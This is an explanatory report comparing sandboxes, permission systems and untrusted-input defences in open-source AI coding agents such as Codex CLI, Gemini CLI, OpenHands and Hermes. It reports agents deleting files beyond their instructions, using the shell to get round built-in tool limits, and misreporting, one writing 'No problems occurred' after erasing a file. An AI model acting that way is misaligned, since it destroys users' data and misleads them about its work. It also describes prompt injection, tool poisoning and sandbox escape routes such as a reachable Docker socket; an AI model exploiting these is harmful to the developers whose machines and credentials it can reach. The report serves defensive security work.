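# Security of open-source AI coding agents: sandboxes, permissions and untrusted input compared

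## What coding agents do, and what they must be protected from

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to work on a codebase. It reads files, edits them, runs commands such as a test suite, and repeats this until the task is done. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) describes a coding agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, assembles the text it reads and limits what it can do. Because the model only produces text and the harness opens files and starts processes, most questions about a coding agent's security are about its harness.

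Several widely used coding agents are open source, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode. They run on the developer's machine and, unless restricted, with the developer's privileges. A command that the model proposes can therefore reach anything the developer can, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and other people's projects. The agents also spend much of their time reading text written by strangers, in dependencies, bug reports and web pages.

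### One request, from prompt to result

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and asks it to fix a failing test. The folder becomes the workspace, the part of the disk where the agent should read and write.

The harness can run code before the model produces any output. It may run hooks, which are commands triggered automatically by set events such as the start of a session. It may also start MCP servers, programs that offer the agent extra tools, such as documentation search, through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server is an ordinary process on the developer's machine. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives an example that consists of a command, npx, and its arguments. npx can download a package from the npm registry and run it.

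The harness then assembles the first prompt from the developer's request, descriptions of the available tools and, usually, a context file such as AGENTS.md, where maintainers record project details like which test runner to use. When a particular kind of task comes up, the harness can also load a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for that kind of task. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, distinguishes the hard runtime controls in the configuration file from the natural-language guidance in AGENTS.md and skills. The model may not follow this guidance, so OpenAI's *Customization* page advises teams to back AGENTS.md with linters and pre-commit checks that enforce the same rules.

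The model's first reply is a tool call, a structured request to read the test file. The harness reads the file, adds its text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which requests the function under test. The model then proposes a shell command to run that one test. The harness has much less control over this step. It implements the file-reading tool itself and can check every path, but a shell command is a string that can start any program on the machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness's policies for its built-in tools do not apply to what happens inside the shell.

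The harness compares the command with its rules and then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to the developer and waits. If the command runs, its output returns to the model as more text. The model proposes an edit, the test runs again, and the loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of another tool call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this cycle for Codex and how the harness manages what fits into the model's limited context. A session can run to hundreds of rounds.

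A coding agent's basic loop doesn't need much code. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent whose only tool is the shell, implements the whole loop in about 100 lines of Python. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the code in the large systems serves purposes other than finishing the task, including safety.

### Attackers' text and the model's own mistakes

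By the end of the session, the model has read the developer's request, the context file, the source code and the test output in a single conversation. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that the agent will read while working, and the model may follow them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, assigns this attack to an external adversary, who cannot talk to the agent but can change something it retrieves. The survey describes this adversary as the most constrained of the attackers it considers and as highly realistic. In the failing-test example, the hidden text could be in a code comment, a dependency's documentation or the bug report the developer linked to.

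The same stranger can also attack in other ways. Tool poisoning puts the instructions in a tool's name or description, so an MCP server can insert them into the prompt before the agent has called any tool. Malicious data can cause harm without giving the model any instructions. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build on a project with a compromised dependency, whose build script silently reads the user's SSH key and changes the shell configuration. The approval prompt shows a routine build command, and the model runs it as a human developer would, without having been deceived. Kim and colleagues also describe attackers who write directly into the user's prompt or tamper with the model or its memory, but those attacks require access that a stranger on GitHub lacks.

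The second danger is that agents can cause harm without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing the filesystem, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack path, and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated impact.

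In one incident, an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another agent, told to delete only the files it had created, removed all the project's code. A third tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't escape the character, which is shorthand for the user's home directory, and so deleted that directory instead. Overwriting was the most common operation among the incidents and exploits (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases where recovery could be judged from the reports, 40% involved unrecoverable data or secrets.

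Users cannot count on the agent to notice when something goes wrong. In 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In one, it wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

Zhong and colleagues then traced the causes of all 290 reports, allowing several per report. The model contributed to 168. Its most common failure was a wrong action (130 reports), and in 56 it did not follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the harness had dropped the instruction from the context while compacting a long session. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21, but it may be more common than that count suggests, because people report what they notice, and a deleted folder is easier to notice than a copied key. The cases that victims never discovered came from security researchers. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these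 counts can't be used to rank the products because nobody has divided them by the number of users.

### Isolation, permission and the handling of untrusted content

A harness can limit the damage, ask before acting, or try to keep strangers' text from steering the model.

Isolation means a sandbox, which limits access to files, the network and processes. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces these limits whatever the model decides, and they also apply to any program that a command starts. In the case of the compromised dependency, a sandbox that hides the SSH directory stops the theft even though neither the model nor the developer suspected anything. But the agent needs write access to the workspace to fix the test, so it can also wreck the workspace, and it can leak any credential available inside the sandbox. Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues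 found 41 reports of sandboxes that did not suit the task, including some that blocked test suites, builds or graphics-card access. Harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off.

Permission covers approval modes, which determine which kinds of action run immediately and which wait for the user, and stored allow rules, which let matching commands run without asking. A person who reads the prompt can catch an action that is technically harmless but unwanted, which no sandbox can do. However, both the rules and the person judge the command string, while the harm lies in the command's effect. A rule that blocks one way of deleting a file leaves countless others. In 77 reports, agents used the shell, or could have used it, to do something a built-in tool would have blocked. Human review can also fail: 80 reports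 involved users who had approved everything in advance, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information to judge the action.

Defences for handling untrusted content vary more than the other two kinds. A harness may mark tool output as data, filter what comes back from the web, or ignore a project's own settings until the user declares the folder trusted. Only these defences target the injection itself rather than its consequences. They do not prevent mistakes the model makes without an injection, and marking text as data would not have helped against the malicious build script, which never passed through the model. A defence that relies on the model to read and respect a label makes a successful injection less likely but does not limit what the agent can do if one succeeds.

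These limits explain why the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, more than the model did. Zhong and colleagues propose making changes reversible. Git does this only in part, since it misses ignored files and keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, holds every change until the user commits it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using it detected and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 stayed pending for the user to reject. The result is good, but the test was small. Reversing changes also doesn't prevent leaks, because no one can undo the reading of a key, so YoloFS has to block that access beforehand, as other protections do.

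Guardrails also have ordinary bugs, which vendors and researchers disclose in advisories. A CVE number is a flaw's identifier in an international public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a GHSA number identifies an advisory in GitHub's database. One flaw often has both. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, mainly by how an attacker reaches it and what a successful attack does. The usual base score does not estimate how likely an attack is.

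### The tools

Barbaste and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how these harnesses work internally. They read the source code of eleven systems, fixed at particular versions available in July 2026, and compared seven subsystems, including safety and permissions. For eight of the systems, they also identified changes since April by using copies they had kept. The study describes the designs without ranking or attacking them, so it can show that a sandbox exists but not that it withstands attack. It also goes out of date quickly. It covers Gemini CLI 0.50.0, and by mid-October Brethof AI was testing 0.64.0 for its *Gemini CLI review*.

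| Tool | Maker | Licence | Form | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache-2.0 | Terminal | Active |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache-2.0 | Terminal | Active, but closed to consumer accounts |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | Server with terminal, editor and desktop clients | Active |
| Cline | Cline Bot Inc. | Apache-2.0 | Editor extension, terminal | Active |
| Roo Code | Roo Code | Apache-2.0 | Editor extension | Ended in May |
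| OpenHands | OpenHands | Open source | Web interface, terminal, SDK | Active in July |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and community | Apache-2.0 | Terminal | Maintenance mode |
| Continue | Continue, now part of Cursor | Apache-2.0 | Editor extensions, terminal | Ended in June |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | Open source | Terminal | Active |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Open source | Terminal | Active in July |
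| Pi | Mario Zechner, earendil-works | Open source | Terminal | Active |
| Hermes | Nous Research | Open source | Terminal, web, messaging apps | Active in July |

OpenAI states its own licence, and Barbaste and colleagues give Google's. *Roo Code Review 2026* (2026) gives the licences for Cline and Roo Code, Trendshift's *Aider-AI/aider* page gives Aider's, and DEV.co gives Continue's. The source for OpenCode's MIT licence is Kilo, a competitor that built its own extension on OpenCode's server. Five tools are marked only "open source", which is Barbaste and colleagues' classification. Brethof AI's *awesome-ai-coding-agents* (2026) still listed Codex CLI, OpenCode, Cline, Pi and Qwen Code as current in October.

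Maintenance matters because an abandoned tool gets no fixes for newly found flaws. Roo Code (2026) announced in April that it would archive its extension, which had more than three million downloads, on May 15, and pointed users to Cline. Continue joined Cursor, and its repository has been read-only since a final 2.0.0 release in June, although Barbaste and colleagues still counted it as active in July. Aider's last stable release dates from February. In May, Google's *Transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) announced that free, Pro and Ultra accounts would lose access to Gemini CLI from June 18 in favour of a closed-source successor. Enterprise licences and paid API keys kept working.

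Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Cursor are not open source, but they serve as comparators here because together they account for 134 of the 290 filesystem reports. The open tools also borrow directly from Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had copied its hook vocabulary word for word and that OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format. Their analysis of Claude Code relies on source code that leaked in March 2026, so the shipping product may differ.

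OpenClaw, often discussed alongside these agents, is a general assistant that people use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It has no code-editing tool and passes coding jobs to other agents through plugins. Hermes is also a messaging assistant, but it has a full set of coding tools, so the table includes it.

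## Operating-system sandboxes in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

An operating-system sandbox limits what a command can do through the kernel, the part of the operating system that every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. Codex CLI runs the model's commands in a sandbox by default, while Gemini CLI includes several sandboxes that are off by default. Both vendors built their sandboxes from existing Linux, macOS and Windows mechanisms, most of which were made for other purposes. Each mechanism protects against only some of the ways a command can do harm.

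### What each mechanism restricts

On Linux, sandboxing relies mainly on namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of some part of the system. A mount namespace can make some folders read-only or hide them from a command. A separate process namespace keeps the command from inspecting or killing the user's other programs. A new network namespace has no outside connection, so uploads and downloads fail whichever program attempts them. Bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a small open-source program, sets up the namespaces and starts the command inside them.

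Sandboxed commands can see anything the harness doesn't hide, including the socket files that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. Docker's background service listens on one of these sockets and has wide powers over the machine, so a sandboxed command that can reach it can use it to do what the sandbox forbids. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the security company Pillar, lists this as a way out of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI and marks it as fixed. Commands inside and outside the namespaces also share one kernel, so a kernel bug can defeat the whole sandbox.

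Bubblewrap usually depends on user namespaces, which let an ordinary user create other kinds of namespace without administrator rights. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because they expose more of the kernel to unprivileged programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends installing the distribution's own Bubblewrap package and gives a command to lift the restriction if it blocks Bubblewrap. The command lifts it for every program on the machine, which is a drawback on a shared computer.

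Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process give up access to files outside a list of folders. Every program the process starts inherits the restriction, and none of them can undo it. But Landlock's rules only grant access, so if one rule makes a folder writable, another can't make a subfolder read-only. Codex needs to do this to protect the `.git` folder in a writable project. Landlock also doesn't restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions. Codex has moved to Bubblewrap and keeps Landlock as a fallback. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the technical notes on the Linux sandbox, the fallback applies only to policies that the older design could express, and policies with more complex nesting stay on Bubblewrap.

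seccomp filters system calls, the requests through which a program asks the kernel to do something. A filter can forbid a program to open network connections, or to read another process's memory. It can't tell a project file from an SSH key, because it examines only the type of call and its raw arguments, and the file's path is stored elsewhere in memory. Codex therefore uses seccomp on top of Bubblewrap, mainly for the network. In April 2026 OpenAI extended the filter to block access to other processes' memory, after noticing that a command running as the same user might tamper with the helper programs that carry its network traffic.

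macOS handles most of this with a single mechanism, Seatbelt. It takes a profile, which is a text file of rules about files, network connections and system services, and applies it to a command and all its descendants. The rules can be as narrow as one path, so a read-only folder inside a writable one is no problem, and Codex can generate a new profile whenever its policy changes. The difficulty is in writing a good profile. macOS offers programs a great many system services, and any service that the profile leaves reachable may act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf.

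Windows had no built-in sandbox that suited Codex. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined in September 2025, so users either approved nearly every command or gave Codex full access. His team looked at AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may run any tool a developer has installed. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the developer's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.

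The team settled on restricted tokens. A token is the object Windows uses to identify which user a process belongs to and what the process may do. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a separate list attached to the token have permission. Codex creates an identity for this list, gives it write access to the workspace and denies it write access to a few folders inside. The list must also include the built-in identity Everyone, so the agent can still write to any folder that Everyone may write to. OpenAI's *Windows* tells users to remove Everyone's write permission from such folders when Codex warns about them.

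A write-restricted token doesn't restrict reading or network access. Codex's first Windows sandbox, the "unelevated" version, set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. This stopped Git and the usual package installers, but a program that ignores the variables can still connect, and Wiesen says the method was never meant to withstand hostile code. The later "elevated" version runs commands under a separate Windows account that firewall rules cut off from the network. It needs an administrator's approval during setup, and some company-managed laptops block steps it requires. If setup fails, Codex can fall back to the unelevated version.

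Microsoft has since begun work on containing agents at the level of Windows itself. As part of that work, *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. A Codex code change of September 17, recorded by Navigara, adds support for MXC and labels both of OpenAI's own Windows sandboxes as legacy. It includes a test to check that commands fail when MXC isn't available.

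### A test run in Codex's workspace-write mode

Codex has three sandbox modes: read-only, workspace-write and full access. The recommended mode for a folder under version control is workspace-write, which lets the agent edit the project and run commands in it without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode from the approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask the user.

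In the earlier example, a developer asked for a failing test to be fixed. If the model proposes to run that test on a Linux machine, Codex first looks for Bubblewrap. It skips any copy in the current folder, so a malicious repository can't supply a fake one. If Bubblewrap isn't installed, Codex uses its own bundled copy.

Bubblewrap then builds the command's view of the disk in layers. It starts by mounting the entire disk read-only. On top of that, it makes the workspace and the temporary folders writable. Finally, it makes three paths inside the workspace read-only again:

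- `.git`, which holds the project's history and also hooks and settings that can make Git run other programs
- `.codex`, which holds project settings for Codex itself
- `.agents`, where a project can keep skills

Without protection for the last two, a command could rewrite the instructions and settings that Codex will load in its next session. The protection covers everything under these paths. In some Git setups, `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex protects that folder too. On Linux, if a protected path doesn't exist yet, the sandbox mounts an empty device at the first missing folder so that a command can't create the path. It does the same at symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, so that a command can't change where the protected path leads.

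The command also gets new user, process and network namespaces. Another kernel setting prevents it from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`, and the seccomp filter is enabled. The test starts only after these limits are in place, and any compiler, package manager or script it launches inherits them all.

These restrictions have little effect on an ordinary test, which can read its dependencies and write its cache into the project. If the test tries to download something or write to a cache in the home directory, the operation fails, and Codex can ask the developer for wider access. Committing the fix also needs permission, because Git has to write to `.git`.

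Suppose the test loads the compromised dependency described earlier, whose script tries to steal an SSH key and change the shell configuration. The script can't change the configuration because the home directory is read-only. It can read the key, since commands can read nearly the whole disk by default, but it has no network connection to send it over. It can still copy the key into a project file that the developer may later publish, or print it in the test output, which Codex passes on to the model.

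Users can close that gap by blocking reads. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a newer system still in beta, in which a rule can make `~/.ssh` or every `.env` file unreadable. But the profiles don't combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex follows the old system and ignores the default profile, including its read restrictions, unless an administrator has imposed profiles. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for files matching a pattern before the sandbox starts. If the user limits how many folder levels it searches, secrets below that level stay readable.

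Many projects need network access to run their tests. Turning it on in workspace-write mode gives commands unrestricted outgoing connections, unless the user also turns on a proxy that checks each destination against a list. With the proxy on, a command stays in its isolated network namespace and can reach only the proxy. By default, the proxy refuses addresses on the local machine or private network, and a rule that blocks a site overrides one that allows it. The proxy also looks up each site's address before connecting, to catch permitted names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that a hostile name server might get around. The proxy's list also doesn't restrict what commands send to permitted sites, so an attacker can send stolen data to any site on it where anyone can post.

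The sandbox covers only the commands that Codex runs. MCP servers, app connectors and browser control have their own controls, so a local MCP server that a user installs for documentation search isn't bound by the sandbox's rules. Files written inside the sandbox can also have effects outside it. The agent may write a build script in the workspace, as the sandbox allows, and another program may later run that script with the user's full privileges.

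### Read-only mode and full access

In read-only mode, Codex treats the workspace like the rest of the disk. It can inspect the project and answer questions, but needs approval to edit a file or use the network. If approval prompts are also turned off, it can only read, which suits automated code review. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit can't be undone from Git history. By default, read-only mode allows Codex to read as much as workspace-write mode does, so it doesn't add privacy.

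Full access removes the limits on files and the network. Approval prompts are a separate setting. A user who sets the approval policy to `never` keeps their chosen sandbox mode, and any command the sandbox blocks fails. To turn off both the sandbox and the prompts, a user combines full access with `never` or passes a single flag that OpenAI nicknames `--yolo`. Full access also changes Codex's web search. The search tool normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which limits exposure to pages an attacker has just edited. With full access, it fetches live pages by default, so the agent reads riskier text without Codex's sandbox to limit what it can do in response. OpenAI suggests using this mode inside a container that supplies its own isolation.

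### Gemini CLI's sandboxes

Gemini CLI has two kinds of sandbox. The older one encloses the entire program, and the newer one, called tool sandboxing, wraps individual operations such as shell commands and file writes. The older design has the advantage of covering local MCP servers, since they start inside the sandbox. But it can't block all network access, because Gemini CLI needs to reach the model.

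On macOS, the default Seatbelt profile, `permissive-open`, reflects that compromise. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, it confines writes to the project directory but allows broad reading and network access. The compromised dependency couldn't change the shell configuration, just as it couldn't in Codex, but it could read the SSH key and send it over the network. Users can select stricter profiles through an environment variable. The strictest, `strict-proxied`, also limits reading and sends network traffic through a proxy.

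On Linux, all of Google's documented methods for confining the whole program use some kind of container, which the next section covers. On Windows, Gemini CLI uses integrity levels. Windows marks processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a process can't write to anything marked higher than itself. Gemini CLI runs commands at the low level and marks the files and folders they need to change as low too.

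OpenAI considered this design for Codex and rejected it. Wiesen objects that the label isn't specific to the agent. Once a workspace is marked low-integrity, every low-integrity process on the machine may be able to write there, including processes that Windows has deliberately restricted. According to Google's guide, the labels also stay on the files after the session ends, until the user resets them by hand. Codex changes permissions on real files too, but it grants them to an identity that only its sandbox uses. Wiesen was explaining OpenAI's choice, not reviewing Gemini CLI, but his objection applies to any harness that labels a workspace this way. OpenAI's approach looks like the safer of the two.

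When the sandbox blocks a command, or when Gemini CLI detects in advance that a command such as `npm install` will need more access, it shows the user which extra folders or network access the command needs. If the user agrees, those permissions apply only to that run, and the rest of the sandbox stays in place.

Two other controls work alongside the sandbox. One is a policy engine that reads rules from TOML configuration files. A rule can allow a tool call, refuse it or require the user's approval. It can also apply only in certain approval modes, so that a planning session follows stricter rules than one with automatic edit approval.

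The other removes credentials from the environment. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, and limiting file access doesn't protect them because a command inherits these variables from the program that starts it. Gemini CLI can strip out variables whose names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `PASSWORD`, and others whose values look like private keys or web addresses with a password inside. This would protect a cloud key in the environment, but not one in a file. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes the removal as automatic, but also lists the setting that enables it as off by default. It is safer to turn it on explicitly.

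### What is on by default

The following table shows which limits apply when a user installs a tool and changes nothing, according to the vendors' documentation from mid-2026.

| Tool and platform | Sandbox on by default | Where commands can write | Network for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, Linux and WSL2 | Yes: Bubblewrap and seccomp | Workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex CLI, macOS | Yes: Seatbelt | Workspace and temporary folders | Off |
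| Codex CLI, Windows | Yes: restricted token, with a separate account and firewall if setup succeeds | Workspace and temporary folders, plus any folder open to Everyone | Off, but weakly enforced if setup fails |
| Gemini CLI, Linux | No: containers available | Anywhere the user can | Open |
| Gemini CLI, macOS | No: Seatbelt available | Anywhere the user can | Open |
| Gemini CLI, Windows | No: integrity levels or containers available | Anywhere the user can | Open |
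| Claude Code | No: Seatbelt or Bubblewrap available | Anywhere the user can | Open |

The Codex rows describe workspace-write mode, though in some setups Codex starts in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. On WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, Codex uses its Linux sandbox. The Gemini CLI and Claude Code rows leave out approval prompts, which hold many commands until the user approves them but don't confine them after that.

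Gemini CLI's settings reference lists tool sandboxing as off by default and the older sandbox as unset. Google's sandboxing guide could mislead readers because it explains how to turn tool sandboxing off, which suggests that it starts on.

When Codex can't enforce a policy on macOS, it refuses to run the command instead of running it unconfined. On Linux and Windows, it refuses policies that the available mechanism can't express. Codex still has fallbacks, such as the unelevated Windows sandbox, and some containers block the features that Bubblewrap needs.

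Claude Code's sandbox is built much like Codex's, but it is optional, as in Gemini CLI, and users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command. It uses sandbox-runtime, a package that Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025 so that other developers could confine their own agents or individual programs such as MCP servers. The package uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. It allows writing only to permitted folders but allows reading wherever the user hasn't blocked it, so SSH keys are readable by default, as they are under Codex. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each site against a list. Codex blocks network access until the user allows it, and using such a proxy requires a separate setting.

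### Starting from "deny" or from "allow"

A Seatbelt profile begins with a default of either "deny", with a list of what the command may do, or "allow", with a list of what it may not do. Both kinds could in principle permit exactly the same operations, but forgetting an entry in a deny-by-default profile breaks a build and prompts a user to complain, whereas forgetting one in an allow-by-default profile leaves a security hole that nobody notices until an attacker or a researcher finds it. An allow-by-default profile also permits any system service that Apple adds later, which a deny-by-default profile would block.

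Pillar found such a gap in Antigravity, the closed-source Google product whose command-line version replaced Gemini CLI for consumer accounts. Antigravity's Seatbelt profile allowed every operation except those on a blocklist. The list omitted some macOS features that the agent could use to run code outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues argue that a language model makes this kind of gap easier to exploit, because an agent can keep trying, write files and combine features that the profile's author never considered together.

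Google accepted the report as a valid security vulnerability but downgraded it as difficult to exploit, reasoning that an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an indirect prompt injection. This is a weak reason to downgrade a vulnerability in a coding agent, because developers open unfamiliar repositories as part of their work and a sandbox is meant to protect them when one is hostile.

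Gemini CLI's default profile begins with "deny" but then allows broad reading and all network access, so you can't judge how safe a profile is from its first line. Each kind of access can be denied or allowed by default. Codex denies writing and networking by default but allows reading. In both Codex and Claude Code, keeping secrets from being read depends on someone remembering every place where a secret might be. A developer who blocks `~/.ssh` but forgets the folder with the cloud credentials leaves those credentials readable, which is the Antigravity mistake on a smaller scale.

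### When the enforcement itself fails

Even a sound sandbox mechanism fails to protect files if the harness gives it the wrong boundary, as happened in Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. OpenAI disclosed the flaw in September 2025 as CVE-2025-59532. When the model proposes a command, the model can also specify the folder to run it in. Codex treated that folder as the writable workspace, even if it was outside the project where the user had started the session. A prompt injection could therefore get the model to write anywhere the user's account could. Network access remained blocked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on the user's starting folder instead of the model's chosen folder.

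Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that version 0.170.0, released on November 18, fixed related bugs in which changing permissions, or starting child threads from an existing session, dropped sandbox restrictions already in force. The release notes don't present this as a security advisory or describe an attack. Like the 2025 bug, these were in OpenAI's code for deciding what to restrict, not in Bubblewrap or the kernel. Cursor also had sandbox flaws in 2026, catalogued as CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549.

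Codex's Linux sandbox has performed well in testing when Codex sets the boundary correctly. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study mainly of approval rules, tested three sets of harmful commands in Codex's read-only sandbox in November, without approval rules. None made a lasting change to a file: 0 of 33 attacks taken from published advisories, 0 of 55 that misused the options of ordinary utilities, and 0 of 28 that tried to alter the workspace or its Git data. Li designed these tests around commands that deceive a checker, so they provide little evidence about attacks on the kernel or on local services, and they did not measure whether a command could read a secret. They do show that a misleading command string does not help an attacker when the kernel blocks the write itself. The result applies only while the sandbox is in place, and OpenAI's documentation describes "allow" rules as a way to let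 chosen commands run outside it.

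## Containers, virtual machines and tools without a sandbox

Codex's sandbox starts with the developer's own disk and removes permissions. Containers and virtual machines start with a separate, nearly empty system, and the user adds the project and whatever else the task needs. An agent can't steal an SSH key that the user hasn't added. As with a deny-by-default profile, forgetting an entry breaks a build rather than giving the agent access it shouldn't have.

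### What a container shares with the host

On Linux, a container is a group of processes with its own view of the disk, the network and the other programs on the machine. It uses the same types of namespace as Bubblewrap, but its files come from an image, such as a small Debian system with Node.js.

Containers share the host's kernel, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* groups Docker containers with Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. A coding agent runs arbitrary code by design, and that code can attack a shared kernel directly. On Macs and Windows machines, Docker runs inside a Linux virtual machine because it only runs on Linux, according to *Advanced Docker Topics*, a guide for developers at the space-physics laboratory LASP. A kernel exploit in a container on those systems gives the attacker the virtual machine and any host folders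 it can reach, but not the Mac or Windows kernel.

A container also shares any folder that the user mounts in it. People usually mount the project folder with write access because the agent has to edit it, so any file it deletes there disappears from the host too. Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product for running agents, has an alternative called clone mode, which mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy to work on.

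Credentials are harder to keep out of a sandbox, because an agent needs a key to call its model. The plain Docker setup in Pi's guide to isolated environments passes the key in as an environment variable, which every command in the container can read. Docker Sandboxes can instead give the agent a placeholder, which a proxy on the host replaces with the real key only in requests to the model provider's address. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox, but a malicious command inside it can still run up the user's bill through the proxy.

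Containers usually have network access as well. Pi's Docker setup doesn't restrict it, and E2B, which rents out hosted sandboxes, allows connections to the open internet by default. Commands in a typical container can read very little, but they can send what they read anywhere, unlike commands in Codex's default sandbox, which can read almost everything but can't send any data out.

### The whole agent or only its tools

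Some setups run the whole harness in the container, while others leave it on the host and send only the commands inside. Running the whole harness in the container also confines its hooks, extensions and local MCP servers, as NVIDIA recommends. Sending only the commands inside keeps the harness's stored credentials out of the container, but any extension that doesn't use the container still runs on the host with the user's rights.

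Gemini CLI's container option runs the whole program in a container, using Docker or Podman, a similar system. On Linux, it can also use gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program so that fewer of them reach the host's kernel. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers it potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

OpenHands originally assumed that every command ran in a sandbox, but its V1 redesign made the sandbox optional. OpenHands' *Overview* lists three options. Docker, the default, runs the agent's server in a container; a remote sandbox runs it on another machine; and the "process" option, labelled "unsafe, but fast", runs it directly on the user's machine. For developers using its SDK, OpenHands' *Workspace* describes the local workspace's isolation as "process-level". This term could mislead a hurried reader, since the same table lists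 access to the host system for that workspace.

OpenHands also supports Apptainer, a container system for university clusters and other shared computers where users can't get administrator rights. OpenHands' *Apptainer Sandbox* notes that Apptainer uses the host's network, whereas Docker gives each container its own. A command inside an Apptainer container can therefore contact services that listen only on the host itself.

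OpenHands promotes its terminal version as easy to install because it needs no Docker and runs commands directly in the developer's environment. Someone who switches to it from the web interface therefore loses the container.

Hermes leaves isolation to interchangeable backends. Barbaste and colleagues counted six in July, and six are still built in, but the set has changed. Nous Research's *Tools & Toolsets* lists the local machine (the default), Docker, SSH to another computer, and the cloud services Modal, Daytona and Vercel Sandbox. Singularity, the older name for Apptainer, is now a plugin. Nous Research recommends SSH for security because the agent then can't modify its own code.

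Hermes's Docker backend makes the container's system files read-only, removes the special powers Linux normally gives an administrator, and limits the container to 256 processes. But all conversations and subagents share one container for as long as Hermes runs, so a malicious package installed during one task is still there for the next. NVIDIA advises destroying and rebuilding such environments regularly.

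When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its usual checks for dangerous commands. Barbaste and colleagues found that it still runs the checks if the user mounts a host folder, which makes sense because a mistake could then damage files on the host.

A backend protects only the operations that go through it. Nous Research's *Terminal Environment Provider Plugins* explains that plugin developers who extend the local backend with a sandbox must also change a setting for file operations. Otherwise, Hermes's file tools read and write files on the host directly, even though shell commands stay in the sandbox. Hermes versions 0.22.5 and earlier ignore the setting.

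The shell is mini-swe-agent's only tool, so running its commands in a container puts all of the model's actions there. It supports Docker, Podman, Apptainer and Bubblewrap, among others. Its own safety features are only limits on steps, cost and time, and an optional confirmation prompt.

| Tool | Where commands run by default | Isolated alternatives | What moves inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | User's machine | Docker, Podman, gVisor | Whole program |
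| OpenHands, web interface | Docker container | Remote server | Agent server |
| Hermes | User's machine | Docker, SSH, three cloud services, plugins | Commands and file tools |
| mini-SWE-agent | User's machine | Docker, Podman, Apptainer, Bubblewrap | Commands |
| Pi | User's machine | Docker, Docker Sandboxes, OpenShell | Whole program |
| Pi with Gondolin | Virtual machine | None needed | Built-in tools and the user's own shell commands |

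OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, and Gondolin is a small virtual machine that Pi can use through an extension. Gondolin leaves Pi's stored credentials on the host, but commands inside the virtual machine inherit the host's environment variables. The code that the virtual machine is meant to isolate can therefore read any API key stored in those variables.

### Virtual machines and SideKernel

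A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the machine, to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with a minimal Linux kernel. Amazon uses microVMs to run customers' code on its Lambda service.

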